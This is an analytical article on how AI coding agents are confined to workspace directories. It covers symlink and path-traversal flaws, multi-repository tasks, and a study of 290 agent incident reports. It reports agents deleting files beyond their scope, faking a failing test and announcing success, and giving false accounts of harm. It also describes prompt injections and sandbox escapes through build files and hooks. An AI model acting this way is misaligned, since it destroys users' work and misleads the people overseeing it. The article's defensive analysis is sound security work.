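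Since version 1.24, Go has offered similar protection on several operating systems through `os.Root`. A programmer opens a directory as a root and uses the root's functions to create, open or remove files. These functions accept `..` and relative symbolic links as long as they stay within the directory. On Unix, the root holds a directory handle and uses the `openat` family of calls with its own checks, so it doesn't depend on `openat2`. Long paths can be much slower to open this way.

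Neil says `os.Root` is meant to defend against things an ordinary user can create, such as symbolic links, but not things that require administrator rights, such as bind mounts. According to the Go documentation, it also doesn't block device files or the special files through which Linux exposes running processes. The protection varies by platform. Where Go runs on top of JavaScript's file functions, a root identifies its directory only by name, and a change between check and use can still defeat the protection.

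Hard links fall between these categories. An ordinary user can often create one, but checking where a path leads won't reveal it. A harness could check how many names a file has and warn the user before changing a file with more than one, but the warnings would be constant in a project full of hard-linked components.

Neil recommends `os.Root` for a program that unpacks archives, because the file names come from an untrusted source, but advises against it for a program that writes wherever its user asks. A coding agent does both. The path in a tool call may come from the developer's request or from a file the model has just read, and the call looks the same to the harness either way. The harness could confine every path to the directory and ask the developer about exceptions, which is roughly what the workspace boundary already does.

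### What the kernel adds

`openat2` and `os.Root` protect only the programs that use them, so using them in a harness's editing tool would not restrict the test runner.

A sandbox covers the test runner as well. If a test in the Linux sandbox that Claude Code and Codex use follows the `server/shared` link into `common` and tries to change a price rule, the write fails because `common` is read-only there. The kernel enforces the limit during the write itself, so there is no gap between checking the path and using it. Reading through the link would normally still succeed.

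A sandboxed command can still change an outside file through an existing hard link. The read-only rule applies to the path a program uses to reach a file, so a file with one name in `server` and another outside is writable through the name in `server`. Linux does not allow new hard links from one mount to another, so a sandboxed command cannot give an outside file a new, writable name in the workspace.

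| Method | `..` and symbolic links that lead out | Change between check and use | Existing hard links | Mounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the path's text | Catches some uses of `..`, misses links | Exposed | Misses them | Misses them |
| Resolve the path, check it, then open it by name | Catches both | Exposed | Misses them | Misses them |
| `openat2` with "beneath" | Refuses both | Closed | Misses them | Allows them unless the program adds a ban |
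| Go's `os.Root` | Refuses both | Closed on most platforms | Misses them | Allows them |
| Linux sandbox with a private mount table | Follows them, then applies the limit where they end | Closed | Allows writing through the inside name | Depends on how the sandbox sets up the table |

MITRE rates the effectiveness of sandboxes against path traversal as "limited", because the protection depends on the particular sandbox and the rest of the application may remain exposed. This caution applies to Claude Code, whose file tools run outside its sandbox.

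A strict boundary also blocks links the developer wants. The discount test may require a change to a price rule in `common`. The developer can add `common` as a second writable directory, which makes the link's effect on the scope explicit.

### Flaws in the public record

In July 2025, advisories appeared for two flaws in the Model Context Protocol's reference filesystem server, a tool server that is supposed to give access only to allowed directories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a check that compared paths as text, so it could accept a file outside an allowed directory if the file's path began with the same characters as the directory's. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) classifies the other flaw as link following, because symbolic links within an allowed directory could give access to files elsewhere. It rates this flaw 7.3 out of 10 (high). The maintainers fixed both flaws,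 and the advisories tell users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1.

One recommended replacement for roots is a list of directories in the server's configuration. The list limits access only if the server resolves paths correctly before comparing them with it.

A year later, the security company Wiz reported a flaw, which it called GhostApproval, in how six coding assistants handled links. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A malicious project could contain a link that looked like an ordinary project file but led to a sensitive file outside the project. When the agent proposed an edit, the approval request showed the link's harmless name. In several of the products, the agent had already identified the real destination, so the defect was in what the user saw.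 Wiz demonstrated the problem with a proof of concept, which shows that an attack was possible but not how often anyone had tried it.

Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the finding as a vulnerability and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not fixed the problem when Mascellino wrote in July 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes a link flaw in the software behind Amazon's assistant to missing validation of symbolic links, which could allow a write outside the workspace's trust boundary. It rates the severity at 8.5 out of 10.

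Wiz advised vendors to resolve links before asking for approval and to flag any write that would land outside the project. That corrects what the user sees, but if the harness then opens the file by name, the path could be redirected to another file while the user is deciding. A safer harness would open the file first, show the user which file the handle refers to, and write through that handle after approval. Pike's method for naming an open file would be wrong here because it returns the name the program used, which in these products was the misleading one. Linux can also report which file was actually opened, which is what the user needs to know.

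### Who answers for a trusted folder?

Anthropic disputed that Claude Code had a vulnerability. According to Mascellino, the company argued that a user who trusts a directory and then approves an edit is responsible for that decision, which puts the case "outside our threat model".

A reasonable argument for this is that a developer who trusts a stranger's project and runs its tests without a sandbox has already let its code run with the developer's full rights. That code could change the same sensitive file without a link or an approval request, so the link gives an attacker little extra.

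But the argument doesn't cover a developer who avoids running the project's code and approves only an edit to what looks like a settings file. That developer relied on a misleading request. The earlier decision to trust the folder doesn't help much either. The developer makes it at the start of the session, when they may not know which links the folder contains, and an update to the project can add more later.

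Trusting a folder is also separate from limiting writes to it. Anthropic states that writes stay in the folder unless the user explicitly allows more. An edit through a link that points outside the folder respects that limit if "in the folder" refers to the path as written, but breaks it if the phrase refers to where the path leads. In the second case, an approval that shows only the path inside the folder is hardly explicit permission to write elsewhere. Most users would surely assume that the limit applies to the file that changes.

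Amazon decided differently in a related case. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) describes a flaw that could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files. Amazon classified the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, even though the bulletin notes that the user must first agree to trust the workspace.

Anthropic has partly addressed its critics' concerns. According to the trade news site Forkast, Claude Code now resolves symbolic links and warns the user about them, starting with a version released on 5 February 2026. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report from November, covers a security researcher's claim that Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code still hides a link's destination in its approval window. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as informational. If the researcher is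 right, a developer who approves an edit in VS Code will not see where the link leads, even though the terminal would show it.

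## What happens when a task spans several repositories?

Fixing the discount test only required changes in `server`, but many ordinary changes involve more than one directory. Suppose three repositories sit side by side in `shop`: `server`, the browser client in `client`, and `common`, a library that holds the price rules and defines the structure of an order. The developer wants to rename one field of an order from `discount` to `discountCode`. `common` defines the field, `server` sends it and `client` displays it, so the shop breaks if only one of them changes.

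*Codex CLI Multi-Directory Workflows* (Vaughan, 2026), an article on an independent blog about Codex, describes almost the same case, in which a single ticket touches a browser front end, a server and a shared package, often in three separate repositories.

### What the rename needs

| Repository | Reads | Writes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | The definition of an order and the code around it | The definition and its tests | The library's tests and build |
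| `server` | Every use of the field | Server code and tests | The server's tests, which load `common` |
| `client` | Every use of the field | Page code and tests | The client's tests and browser build, which load `common` |

To commit its work, the agent must also write to git's data in each repository. The tools it runs read settings from the developer's home directory, and the package manager keeps a cache there.

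An agent started in `server` can do about a third of this task. Its commands can normally read the other two repositories, so it can find every use of the field, but its edits there will fail or need approval.

An agent started in `shop` can make all the edits. But it also gets access to everything else in `shop`, including the price list, anything the developer adds later and, say, `deploy`, a repository with the passwords for the live site. If the starting directory is outside a repository, trusting it in Claude Code doesn't extend to git repositories nested inside it, so a developer who trusts `shop` has trusted none of the three projects. Claude Code also takes most project settings only from the starting directory. If `server` has a rule that denies access to its password file, that rule doesn't apply in a session started in `shop`.

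Adding the three directories separately is the closest fit. It allows every edit and leaves out `deploy` and the price list. But it includes all of each repository, even though the rename may touch only a dozen files, and it still leaves out the package cache. The developer could hardly have listed those files in advance, because finding them is part of the task.

### Why one repository isn't self-contained

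Even the discount test depends on files outside `server`. Package caches are a common example. *Antigravity sandbox blocks uv cache sentinel `.git`, causing `uv run` failures*, a user's bug report, describes a problem with the Python package manager `uv`, which puts small files named `.git` in its cache in the home directory to stop git from indexing the cache. The sandbox in Google's Antigravity refused access to these files, although they aren't repositories, and ordinary commands failed. Presumably the sandbox was protecting git data and identified it by filename.

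Giving the agent access to the cache fixes this, but it can affect every project on the computer because they all use the same cache. OpenAI suggests adding only the cache and temporary paths that a workflow needs, and warns that writes to shared directories are sensitive because other tools or users may later run those files outside the sandbox.

Linked packages are another reason for an agent to look outside its workspace. During development, a package manager can install `common` in `server` as a symbolic link to the neighbouring repository, so that the server's tests always use the latest version of the library. Every test run then executes code from outside the workspace. If the agent edits the library through the link, Claude Code's file tools treat the edit as a write outside the workspace. According to Anthropic, the mode that normally accepts edits automatically won't accept this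 one, and in auto mode the user gets a request that names the real path, unless a rule already allows the write.

Confining an agent to a Git worktree cuts it off from the repository's history. A worktree is an extra working copy of a repository, which lets two people or agents work on different branches at once. It has its own source files, but its `.git` is a small file that points to the original repository's data, which is stored outside the worktree.

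In *Sandboxing blocks access to the .git file of a git worktree*, a Cursor user reported that every git command failed because the sandbox wouldn't let git read even the worktree's .git pointer file. Even with that read allowed, the user expected to have to make the whole original repository readable and writable, which somewhat defeats the purpose of giving the agent a separate copy.

Claude Code can create worktrees itself, and these can also share files and approvals even though their directories are separate. To save disk space, a project can link each worktree's folder of installed components to the one in the main checkout. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, Claude Code saves that approval in the main checkout, and it applies in the other worktrees too.

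Docker offers a cleaner separation for agents in its sandboxes. In clone mode, the agent works on a complete clone with its own history and can only read the original repository. Its changes stay in the sandbox until the user fetches a branch or the agent pushes one to a remote server.

### Adding directories

Claude Code users can add a directory when they start a session, during the session, or permanently in a settings file. The agent has the same permissions in an added directory as in the first one. It can read files without asking, and the current mode governs its edits. A developer who adds `common` only so the agent can look something up therefore also allows edits there, unless they add a rule against them.

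A project's settings can list other directories to add to the workspace. Anthropic recommends this for neighbouring directories that everyone on a team needs. A settings file committed to `client` could therefore list `server`. Claude Code adds the listed directories only after the user trusts the folder, and the trust dialog shows them, so an attentive user can catch a surprising one.

In Codex, the equivalent is a writable root, a directory under which a sandboxed agent may change files. OpenAI presents writable roots as a way to work across directories without removing the sandbox, but says a rule for a specific command often suits a specific exception better. Codex's permission profiles are more precise and would let the developer make `server` and `client` writable but `common` read-only.

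Profiles can also combine directories that different people chose. In one of OpenAI's examples, an organisation's configuration adds a server project to a profile and a user's configuration adds a mobile app to it, so Codex applies the profile to both. The developer may have forgotten, or never known, that the profile includes the server project.

Adding a directory never narrows the scope, but users can mistakenly think it does. Vaughan (2026), in *Multi-Folder Projects in Codex*, warns of a bug in which Codex's editing tool ignores the list of added directories and writes outside the permitted ones. But according to its title, the bug report he cites is about writes "anywhere under" the starting directory, which Codex normally permits. The person who filed it may have expected the added directory to replace the starting one.

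OpenAI's desktop app allowed only one folder per project until 23 July 2026. Now a project can have several, one of them primary. New chats, git operations and the search for instructions and settings use the primary folder, while the others "remain available for file search, reading, and editing", according to release notes quoted by the Apple news site 9to5Mac. According to Vaughan, every folder gets the same access, but the panel that displays changes covers only the primary one. If the developer makes `server` primary and reviews the rename in that panel, they won't see the edits to `client` and `common`.

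The Codex extension for code editors may be further behind. A forum question, *How to configure multi-project directory access for Codex extension*, reports that it seemed to reach only the first project in a workspace with several. In July, Vaughan still listed better support for such workspaces as an outstanding request.

None of this lets Codex finish the job alone, because Codex keeps git's data read-only in each root. The developer has to approve the commits or make them by hand, one per repository. A person working without Codex would also need separate commits, because a git commit can't span repositories. *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access* reports that this restriction pushed people towards repeated approvals or broader permissions than they wanted. Its solution is a small tool server that lets Codex inspect changes, prepare a branch and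 commit exactly the files it names, but not contact a remote server. Codex can then commit without general write access to git's data.

Agents that run on a vendor's servers can have a stricter limit. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub sets up for each task. As of June 2026, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that in each task the agent can change only the repository the user specifies, on one branch, and opens exactly one pull request (a proposed change for others to review). GitHub says the agent can't read other repositories by default, but a repository's tool-server settings can widen its read access. Microsoft's training course *Agent execution limits and protections* says without qualification that the agent can't access other repositories. The settings don't widen write access, so the rename would take three tasks.

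### What crossing the line costs

Zhong and colleagues measured what happens when an agent has to work outside its project. They wrote 112 tasks, each requiring a single operation, such as reading, patching, moving or deleting a file, copying a directory, or searching for text. They combined 18 operations with five to seven kinds of path. Some paths stayed in the project, some led outside it, and some went through a symbolic link.

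Each run started from fresh files. A driver program operated the agent through a simulated terminal and approved every request, choosing "don't ask again" where it could. After the agent finished or three minutes passed, a checker compared the files with the expected result. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to use shell commands to make the products comparable.

The researchers tested Claude Code 2.1.45 and Copilot CLI 0.0.411, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6; Codex 0.101.0 with GPT-5.3-Codex; and Gemini CLI 0.29.0 with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. They also ran Claude Code on YoloFS, their own file system, which asks the user about a path when a command tries to use it. These versions are now old (Anthropic's documentation refers to Claude Code 2.1.292), so the figures are better evidence about the designs than about today's products.

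| Configuration | Success inside | Success outside | Success through links | Requests per task inside | Requests per task outside | Requests per task through links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 97% | 95% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Code on YoloFS | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Copilot CLI | 100% | 97% | 86% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
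| Gemini CLI | 92% | 55% | 63% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

Gemini CLI failed 45% of the tasks outside the project even though the driver approved everything. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a built-in policy that blocks paths outside the project. Gemini's retries raised its average to 3.0 tool calls per outside task and 5.7 per task through a link. The policy may not be the whole explanation, since Gemini also failed 8% of the tasks inside the project, where the other four configurations failed none. Gemini also used a different model from the other four, so the experiment can't separate the model's mistakes from the harness's.

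Claude Code and Copilot make a fairer comparison because they ran the same model. Both completed 97% of the outside tasks, but Copilot interrupted the user 1.8 times per task and Claude Code 1.1 times. That difference must come mainly from the harness.

Codex never failed, but it needed 2.1 tool calls per outside task, about twice as many as Claude Code, because it reran each blocked command without the sandbox once the user agreed. Its 100% success rate therefore depends on the user always agreeing. Codex asked for permission slightly less than once per outside task on average, probably because its sandbox already allows reading.

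The approval requests also indicate how closely each product ties approval to the project boundary. In Codex, tasks inside the project averaged no requests and tasks outside it averaged 0.8, so nearly every request meant that the agent was leaving the project. In Claude Code, the averages were 0.8 and 1.1, so a user couldn't learn much from a request about whether the agent was leaving the project.

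These figures probably understate the problem for the web shop, because each task had only one operation, whereas the rename needs a series of edits in two outside repositories. "Don't ask again" may not help much in Codex either. Zhong and colleagues found that its commands were up to 330 characters long, and a rule saved for such a specific command may never match again. A developer who expects to work across repositories would do better to add them at the start, so that the agent has access to all three for the whole session.

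### More than the sum of its parts

A single agent with access to two directories can carry material from one to the other, which two agents with one directory each cannot do. A developer who would let an agent work in `server`, and would let an agent work in `client`, may therefore still not want one agent to work in both.

Suppose `client` and `common` are open source and `server` is private. The server's tests include some orders from real customers. While renaming the field, the agent needs a sample order for a client test, and it copies one from the server's tests. The rules allowed both the read and the write but didn't address the combination, and customer data is now in a repository that the developer publishes.

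The number of routes from one directory into another grows faster than the number of directories. An agent that can read *r* directories and write to *w* of them has *w* × (*r* − 1) routes. If it can read and write to all of them, one directory gives no routes, two give two, and three give six. In the web shop, two of the six routes lead from the private repository to a public one.

Letting an agent that works in the other directories also write to `server` creates a different risk. Strangers can contribute to `client`, so a file there could contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads while working and treats as an instruction. The injection could damage only `client` if the agent were confined to that directory, but an agent with access to all three could also change the private server code.

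If the developer starts Claude Code in `client` and adds `server`, the agent gets access to the files in both, but Claude Code loads hooks and permission rules from `client`'s project settings, not `server`'s. A rule in `server` that denies access to its password file would not apply. Codex's profiles avoid this problem because a profile's rules for workspace roots apply inside each root.

The first of two good objections to the argument is that it assumes an agent started in `client` cannot already read `server`. By default it can, because shell commands in both Claude Code and Codex can read most of the disk. So *r* is enormous before the developer adds anything, and the route from the private repository to the public one already exists. Adding `server` makes it easier for the agent's file tools to read the private files and allows writes to them, but it doesn't create that route. The argument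 therefore applies only to people who have limited what the agent can read. For everyone else, the situation is worse than the argument supposes, because keeping the agent to one directory restricts only its writes.

The other objection is that a file written into `client` isn't published until someone commits it and pushes it to a public server. By default, both products block sandboxed commands from using the network. A developer can also have Claude Code ask before every push, even when other sandboxed commands run without approval. This safeguard helps, but Anthropic notes that such a rule matches the text of a command and misses a push written in another form. The remaining protection is the developer's own review, and a plausible sample order in a test file is easy to miss in a change that covers three repositories.

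### Read-only additions, separate agents and one big repository

The mildest remedy is to let the agent read an added directory without changing it. Codex's permission profiles can do this directly. In Claude Code, the developer can add the directory, write a rule that denies edits to it, and turn on the sandbox so that the rule also applies to programs the agent starts. Read-only access is a sensible default for the many tasks that only need to look things up in a second repository.

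Making a repository read-only doesn't help with the rename, which has to change all three. It can also protect the wrong thing. If `server` is private and the developer makes it read-only, the agent can't damage its code but can still read it and copy it into either public repository. To keep the code secret, the developer would have to make the public repositories read-only while the agent works in `server`.

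A stricter remedy is to use one agent per repository, as Copilot's cloud agent requires. It would work quite well for this rename. One agent adds the new field to `common` and leaves the old one in place. Two others then switch `server` and `client` to the new name, and a final task removes the old field. The agents need to share only the new field's name, which the developer can put in each request. Anything that moves between the repositories goes through a person or a published version of the library.

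The sessions have to be separate, though. Claude Code lets the user move a session from one directory to another, but it keeps the conversation, so anything the agent read in `server` is still available to it in `client`. Separate sessions on one computer may also share more than the developer intends. Codex's default workspace includes temporary directories, where one session could leave a file that another reads. Its commands can also read the neighbouring repository directly.

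Separate agents are less suited to a change whose details emerge along the way. Anthropic advises handling a change that touches several packages in one session, because separate sessions would have to repeat the same decisions and might make them differently. Anthropic offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible. If the developer wanted to redesign how discounts work, an agent that could see only the client would have to guess what the server was going to send. No single agent could run the new client against the new server.

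Some companies avoid the problem by keeping all their code in one large repository, often called a monorepo. The rename is then one commit and one set of changes to review. Usually, anyone who can read a monorepo can read all of it, so copying a sample order from the server's folder to the client's doesn't reveal it to anyone new. This is a better answer to the argument about unions than the other two, but a company that wants to publish its client and keep its server private can't use it.

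In a monorepo, the workspace fits most tasks worse. An agent started at the top to repair the discount test can also rewrite every other team's code. Anthropic suggests starting in the folder of the package that needs work, partly to keep irrelevant material out of the model's input. But its own example involves a shared type that two packages import. An agent started in one package can't change that type without access to the neighbouring folder, so the developer has to add directories again, even within a single repository.

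Claude Code has a setting that fits the directory more closely to the task. When it creates a worktree, it can write to disk only the folders listed in the setting and the files at the top of the repository. The developer could have a temporary workspace with the server and the shared library but none of the other packages. Anthropic offers this to save time and space, not for security, and the omitted files are still in git's data. All the worktrees in a session use the same list, so if one helper agent needs the server and another needs the client, both agents get both folders.

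## Does staying inside the directory keep the harm inside?

Adding or removing a directory changes where an agent can write. How much that affects safety depends on where agents do damage, and the best evidence so far is the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### The 290 reports

The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are issues that users filed on GitHub. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts, and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

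They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 were weaknesses, flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers first read 100 reports by hand to settle the labels for causes and effects. An agent then labelled all 290. The researchers checked its labels against their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest, and refined the definitions as they went.

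Some of the reports on the list don't really describe misuse, such as requests for new features and complaints that a harness kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. Those complaints help explain why people switch protections off, but no files were lost. The figures on harm come only from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row below excludes reports where the answer was unknown.

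| | Share of incidents and exploits |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm fell | Inside the project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets outside the project 13% |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
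| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

42% of the cases involved harm outside the project, which is a good argument for having a boundary. The other 58% happened where a workspace boundary lets the agent write.

Nobody knows how many sessions there were, so these percentages don't show how likely a session is to end badly. The study can't be used to rank the products either, because Claude Code's 97 reports may reflect its number of users or just a busy public issue tracker. The reports are also spread unevenly over the period. About half of Claude Code's have issue numbers between roughly 32,500 and 35,200, so users probably filed them within a short time of each other.

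Selection also distorts the split between inside and outside, in both directions. A wiped drive makes a better story than an overwritten file that git restored in a minute, and security researchers look for stolen passwords, so both probably inflate the outside share. On the other hand, people can report only the harm they notice. The cases that victims never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved stolen credentials. No such group looks for silent damage to a project's code.

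The figures also depend on how people ran their agents. If a sandbox blocks a deletion in the home directory, there is no victim to report it, but most of the harnesses in the study leave the sandbox off by default or offer a way around it. If every user had enforced the boundary, nearly all the remaining harm would presumably have been inside the directory. The study therefore establishes that each kind of harm happens, but not how common each kind is.

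### Needed and harmful, inside and outside

A directory would be an ideal boundary if it contained everything a task needed and nothing harmful. Users have reported needed things and harmful things both inside and outside the directory.

| | Needed for the task | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | Edits to source files in subfolders, which a bug in Codex's Windows sandbox blocked | Claude Code discarded two days of uncommitted work on a company's infrastructure code |
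| Outside the project | Temporary files that git relied on on a Mac, which Codex's read-only review mode blocked | The Codex app for Windows deleted more than 370 GB of a user's files |

The workspace rule gives the right answer for the source files and the 370 GB, but it was not enforced in those cases because the sandbox had a bug and the Windows user had given Codex full access. Newer models still make the second kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. A working boundary would have prevented the deletion despite the agent's error.

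The rule gives the wrong result for the uncommitted work and the temporary files even when it works perfectly. Moving the boundary doesn't help much, because a wider one unblocks more work but also exposes more files.

The causes that Zhong and colleagues counted are consistent with this. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but did too much, which the researchers call wrong scope. Confining the agent to a directory limits this only when the extra actions would fall outside that directory. One user asked Claude Code to remove a directory if it was empty, and it removed the directory with unique files still in it. In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. A report can have several causes, so these counts overlap.

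Sandbox misfit, with 41 reports, covers sandboxes that were too strict for legitimate work or too loose within their own limits. For instance, Codex's sandbox blocked the graphics processor that machine-learning developers needed for their programs, so they turned off the protections. The broader category of rigid policy has 130 reports and includes any fixed rule that allowed misuse or got in the way of the task. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

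Zhong and colleagues conclude that rules fixed in advance don't suit agents, because what an agent needs depends on the task. That is a little too strong, since a fixed rule against writing to the home directory suits nearly every programming task, and the exceptions are easy to name. The conclusion holds better inside the project, where one task may center on a file that the next must not touch.

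### Damage that never leaves the project

When the developer of the web shop types "fix the failing test", the quickest way for the agent to make the test pass is to change the test. A Cursor user found that the agent had replaced a failing test with one that always passes and then announced success. If the shop's agent did the same, customers would keep paying the wrong total, even though the agent had stayed in `server`, deleted no other file and leaked nothing.

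A rule about location can't easily prevent agents from tampering with tests, because tests sometimes do need editing. After agents had repeatedly altered and faked tests, one developer made the test files read-only. This works when the developer knows in advance that the tests are right. It also gives the agent less authority than access to the whole project would, and the developer had to set it up by hand.

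The damage can also come from a command that looks harmless. Zhong and colleagues built 11 projects, each 10 to 41 lines of code, in which a routine command such as a build or clean-up script also destroyed or overwrote project files. Some scripts were easy to read, but others hid the damage behind several layers or in a compiled program. Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. Gemini did so in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, and Codex asked to rerun them without it, but its request showed only the command, not its effects.

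The researchers designed these projects to deceive, so the failure rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. The failures still show that an agent can learn little about what a command does from its name. In several cases the scripts were readable, and the agent could have seen what damage they would do by reading them before running them.

An agent can also expose or destroy secrets without leaving the directory. Projects often keep passwords in a file called `.env`, and one user found that Codex had read it without asking while exploring the project to repair a test. Another agent, Cline, replaced a whole `.env` file with a single line, destroying the credentials in it. The owner can restore an overwritten file from a backup, but has to replace a leaked password.

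Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. For a web shop, this means moving the passwords out of `server` and making the new location unreadable to sandboxed commands, which can otherwise read most of the disk. Some tests will then fail because they need a password. Where the product supports it, the harness can avoid this by putting a placeholder in the sandbox and replacing it with the real password in outgoing requests.

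### What version control can restore

Git, the usual answer to worries about damage inside a project, can usually undo damage to committed files, which accounts for many of the easy recoveries. But it can restore only what it has stored, and Zhong and colleagues list several gaps.

Git doesn't hold uncommitted changes. In at least a dozen of the 290 reports, the agent destroyed such work with git commands that discard changes or return the project to an earlier state. Codex users lost six hours of restructuring in one case, and in another lost unrelated edits that the agent discarded to make a tidy set of changes to submit. Claude Code deleted three days of work that a user had set aside in git's temporary store, despite a written rule against the command it used. When asked about the rule, the agent produced the explanation "I get focused on solving the problem and skip the step of checking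 the ..."

Git also leaves out files that the project tells it to ignore. These are often sensitive, such as `.env`, or too large to store. A user of Claude Code lost 11 hours of output from an image-recognition program this way, and another lost 50 sound samples they had picked by hand over seven sessions. A developer might not think of such files as work, because they aren't code.

The Git history is also stored inside the project, in the `.git` folder. One agent deleted that folder, along with more than 76 commits that existed nowhere else. Codex keeps `.git` read-only by default, which guards against this loss but doesn't protect uncommitted files.

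Most of this is easy to remedy. A developer who commits before each session and pushes the commits to another computer can lose only work done during the session and files that git ignores. Git also keeps discarded commits for some weeks, so an expert can often retrieve them. It is odd that a harness will let an agent work in a folder full of uncommitted changes, at most recommending a commit first. Refusing to start or saving a copy first would delay the user by a few seconds.

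Version control can also spread damage. In *Auto deleted files*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, FinDevAI reported that the agent deleted 900 of a repository's 1,024 files and passed the deletions on to the live server through GitHub. This is one user's account, and the user, who had already repaired the damage, declined to give details when Cursor's staff asked. But many teams have their server copy whatever arrives in the main repository, so a deletion pushed from the workspace also removes the file from the website.

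### Files that other programs run

Like that server, many programs act on the contents of a workspace. A build tool follows the instructions in a build file, and git runs scripts called hooks at set moments, such as just before a commit. A code editor may start tasks that the project defines. An automated-build service tests each new version of the code on its own computers, following settings stored in the repository. In each case, an agent with permission to write to `server` can decide what a program outside the sandbox will do.

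| File in the workspace | What sets it off | Whose rights it runs with |
|---|---|---|
| Version-control hooks | Committing, pushing and other git actions | The developer's |
| Build files | Building the project or installing its components | The developer's |
| Editor tasks | Opening the project in the editor | The developer's |
| Automated-build settings | Pushing to the shared repository | The build service's, which may include passwords for the live site |

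Suppose the agent repairing the discount test adds a faulty clean-up step to the shop's build file. Inside the sandbox, the step can't delete anything outside `server`, but when the developer later builds the shop in an ordinary terminal, it can delete any of the developer's files. This can happen by accident, but an attacker could also cause it deliberately through a prompt injection.

In July 2026, security researchers reported this pattern in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

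Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide for people who run agents in Docker's sandboxes, recommends treating the files an agent has changed like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The developer should review them before committing, building or even opening the project in an editor, since any of these can start code the developer never chose to run. Docker singles out Git hooks because they don't appear when the developer asks Git what has changed, so the developer has to check the hooks folder separately. The same Git command also leaves out new files that haven't been added to Git yet.

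The comparison with an outside contributor is useful, but an agent's edits usually face fewer safeguards than a stranger's pull request. A pull request stays separate until someone accepts it. By default, an agent's edits in a Docker sandbox appear in the developer's own files immediately, and an editor that already has the project open may act on them before anyone reviews them. Docker can put the agent's work on a separate branch, but it calls this a convenience and not a security boundary, because the agent can still write to the whole repository. Staging the changes separately until the user accepts them would restore the pull request's sequence of review before use. Build services also commonly withhold passwords from a stranger's pull request, but they have no reason to withhold them from changes the developer pushes, even if an agent wrote every line.

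People may not do the reviewing. Vendors adopted the sandbox because people stopped reading approval requests, and Docker's advice gives them something else to read. This is probably a better use of their attention, because a set of changes shows what the agent did and comes once per session, whereas the old requests came with every command. A developer who reads code changes before committing can check four kinds of file at the same time. It would help if the harness listed those files separately, since even a short change to a hook can be important.

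The boundary can't block this route by making all such files read-only, because agents have to edit some of them to do their work. Claude Code and Codex protect hooks and some settings, which few tasks need to change. But adding a component to the shop means editing its build file, and a developer may well ask an agent to repair the automated build. Someone will also run the source code later with more rights than the agent had, and an agent can't program without writing source code.

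### When the project sets the agent's permissions

Some files in the workspace affect the agent itself. Claude Code takes permission rules, hooks and sandbox settings partly from the project. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it combines the lists of writable paths from the organisation, the user and the project, so a project can add to them. Anyone who can edit the project's settings file, which is inside the workspace, can therefore change where the agent is allowed to write.

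An agent could do this by editing the settings that will govern its next session. Protected paths exist largely to stop that, and they work as long as the list of paths is complete. Cursor's protection has had gaps. One of the vulnerabilities in Zhong and colleagues' collection let the agent create new editor settings files without approval. A later one involved another kind of workspace file that the earlier protection didn't cover. In a third, the protection distinguished capital from small letters on file systems that treat them as the same. Each flaw could have allowed a prompt injection to run an attacker's code. A complete list would have to cover the settings files of every program that might read them, including programs that don't exist yet.

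Protected paths don't guard against settings that were in the project before the agent started, such as a stranger's rules approving commands in advance. Because of a flaw from 2025, Cursor's command-line version automatically loaded such a configuration, which overrode the user's own list of approved commands.

Trust prompts address this, as long as the harness ignores the project's settings until the user accepts. Claude Code did not always ignore them. In the most direct of the cases reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, a developer who only copied a repository to review a proposed change could have triggered a hook before the prompt appeared. Anthropic has fixed the order and advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

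Even a better-timed prompt would have a weakness, because Anthropic saves the user's acceptance for the directory, whose contents change whenever the user fetches a colleague's work. Unless the harness prompts again when the settings change, an acceptance given in March covers a hook that someone adds in June. The user also has to judge a whole project with one answer, usually before reading any of it, and refusing is unappealing to someone who has just copied the project to work on it.

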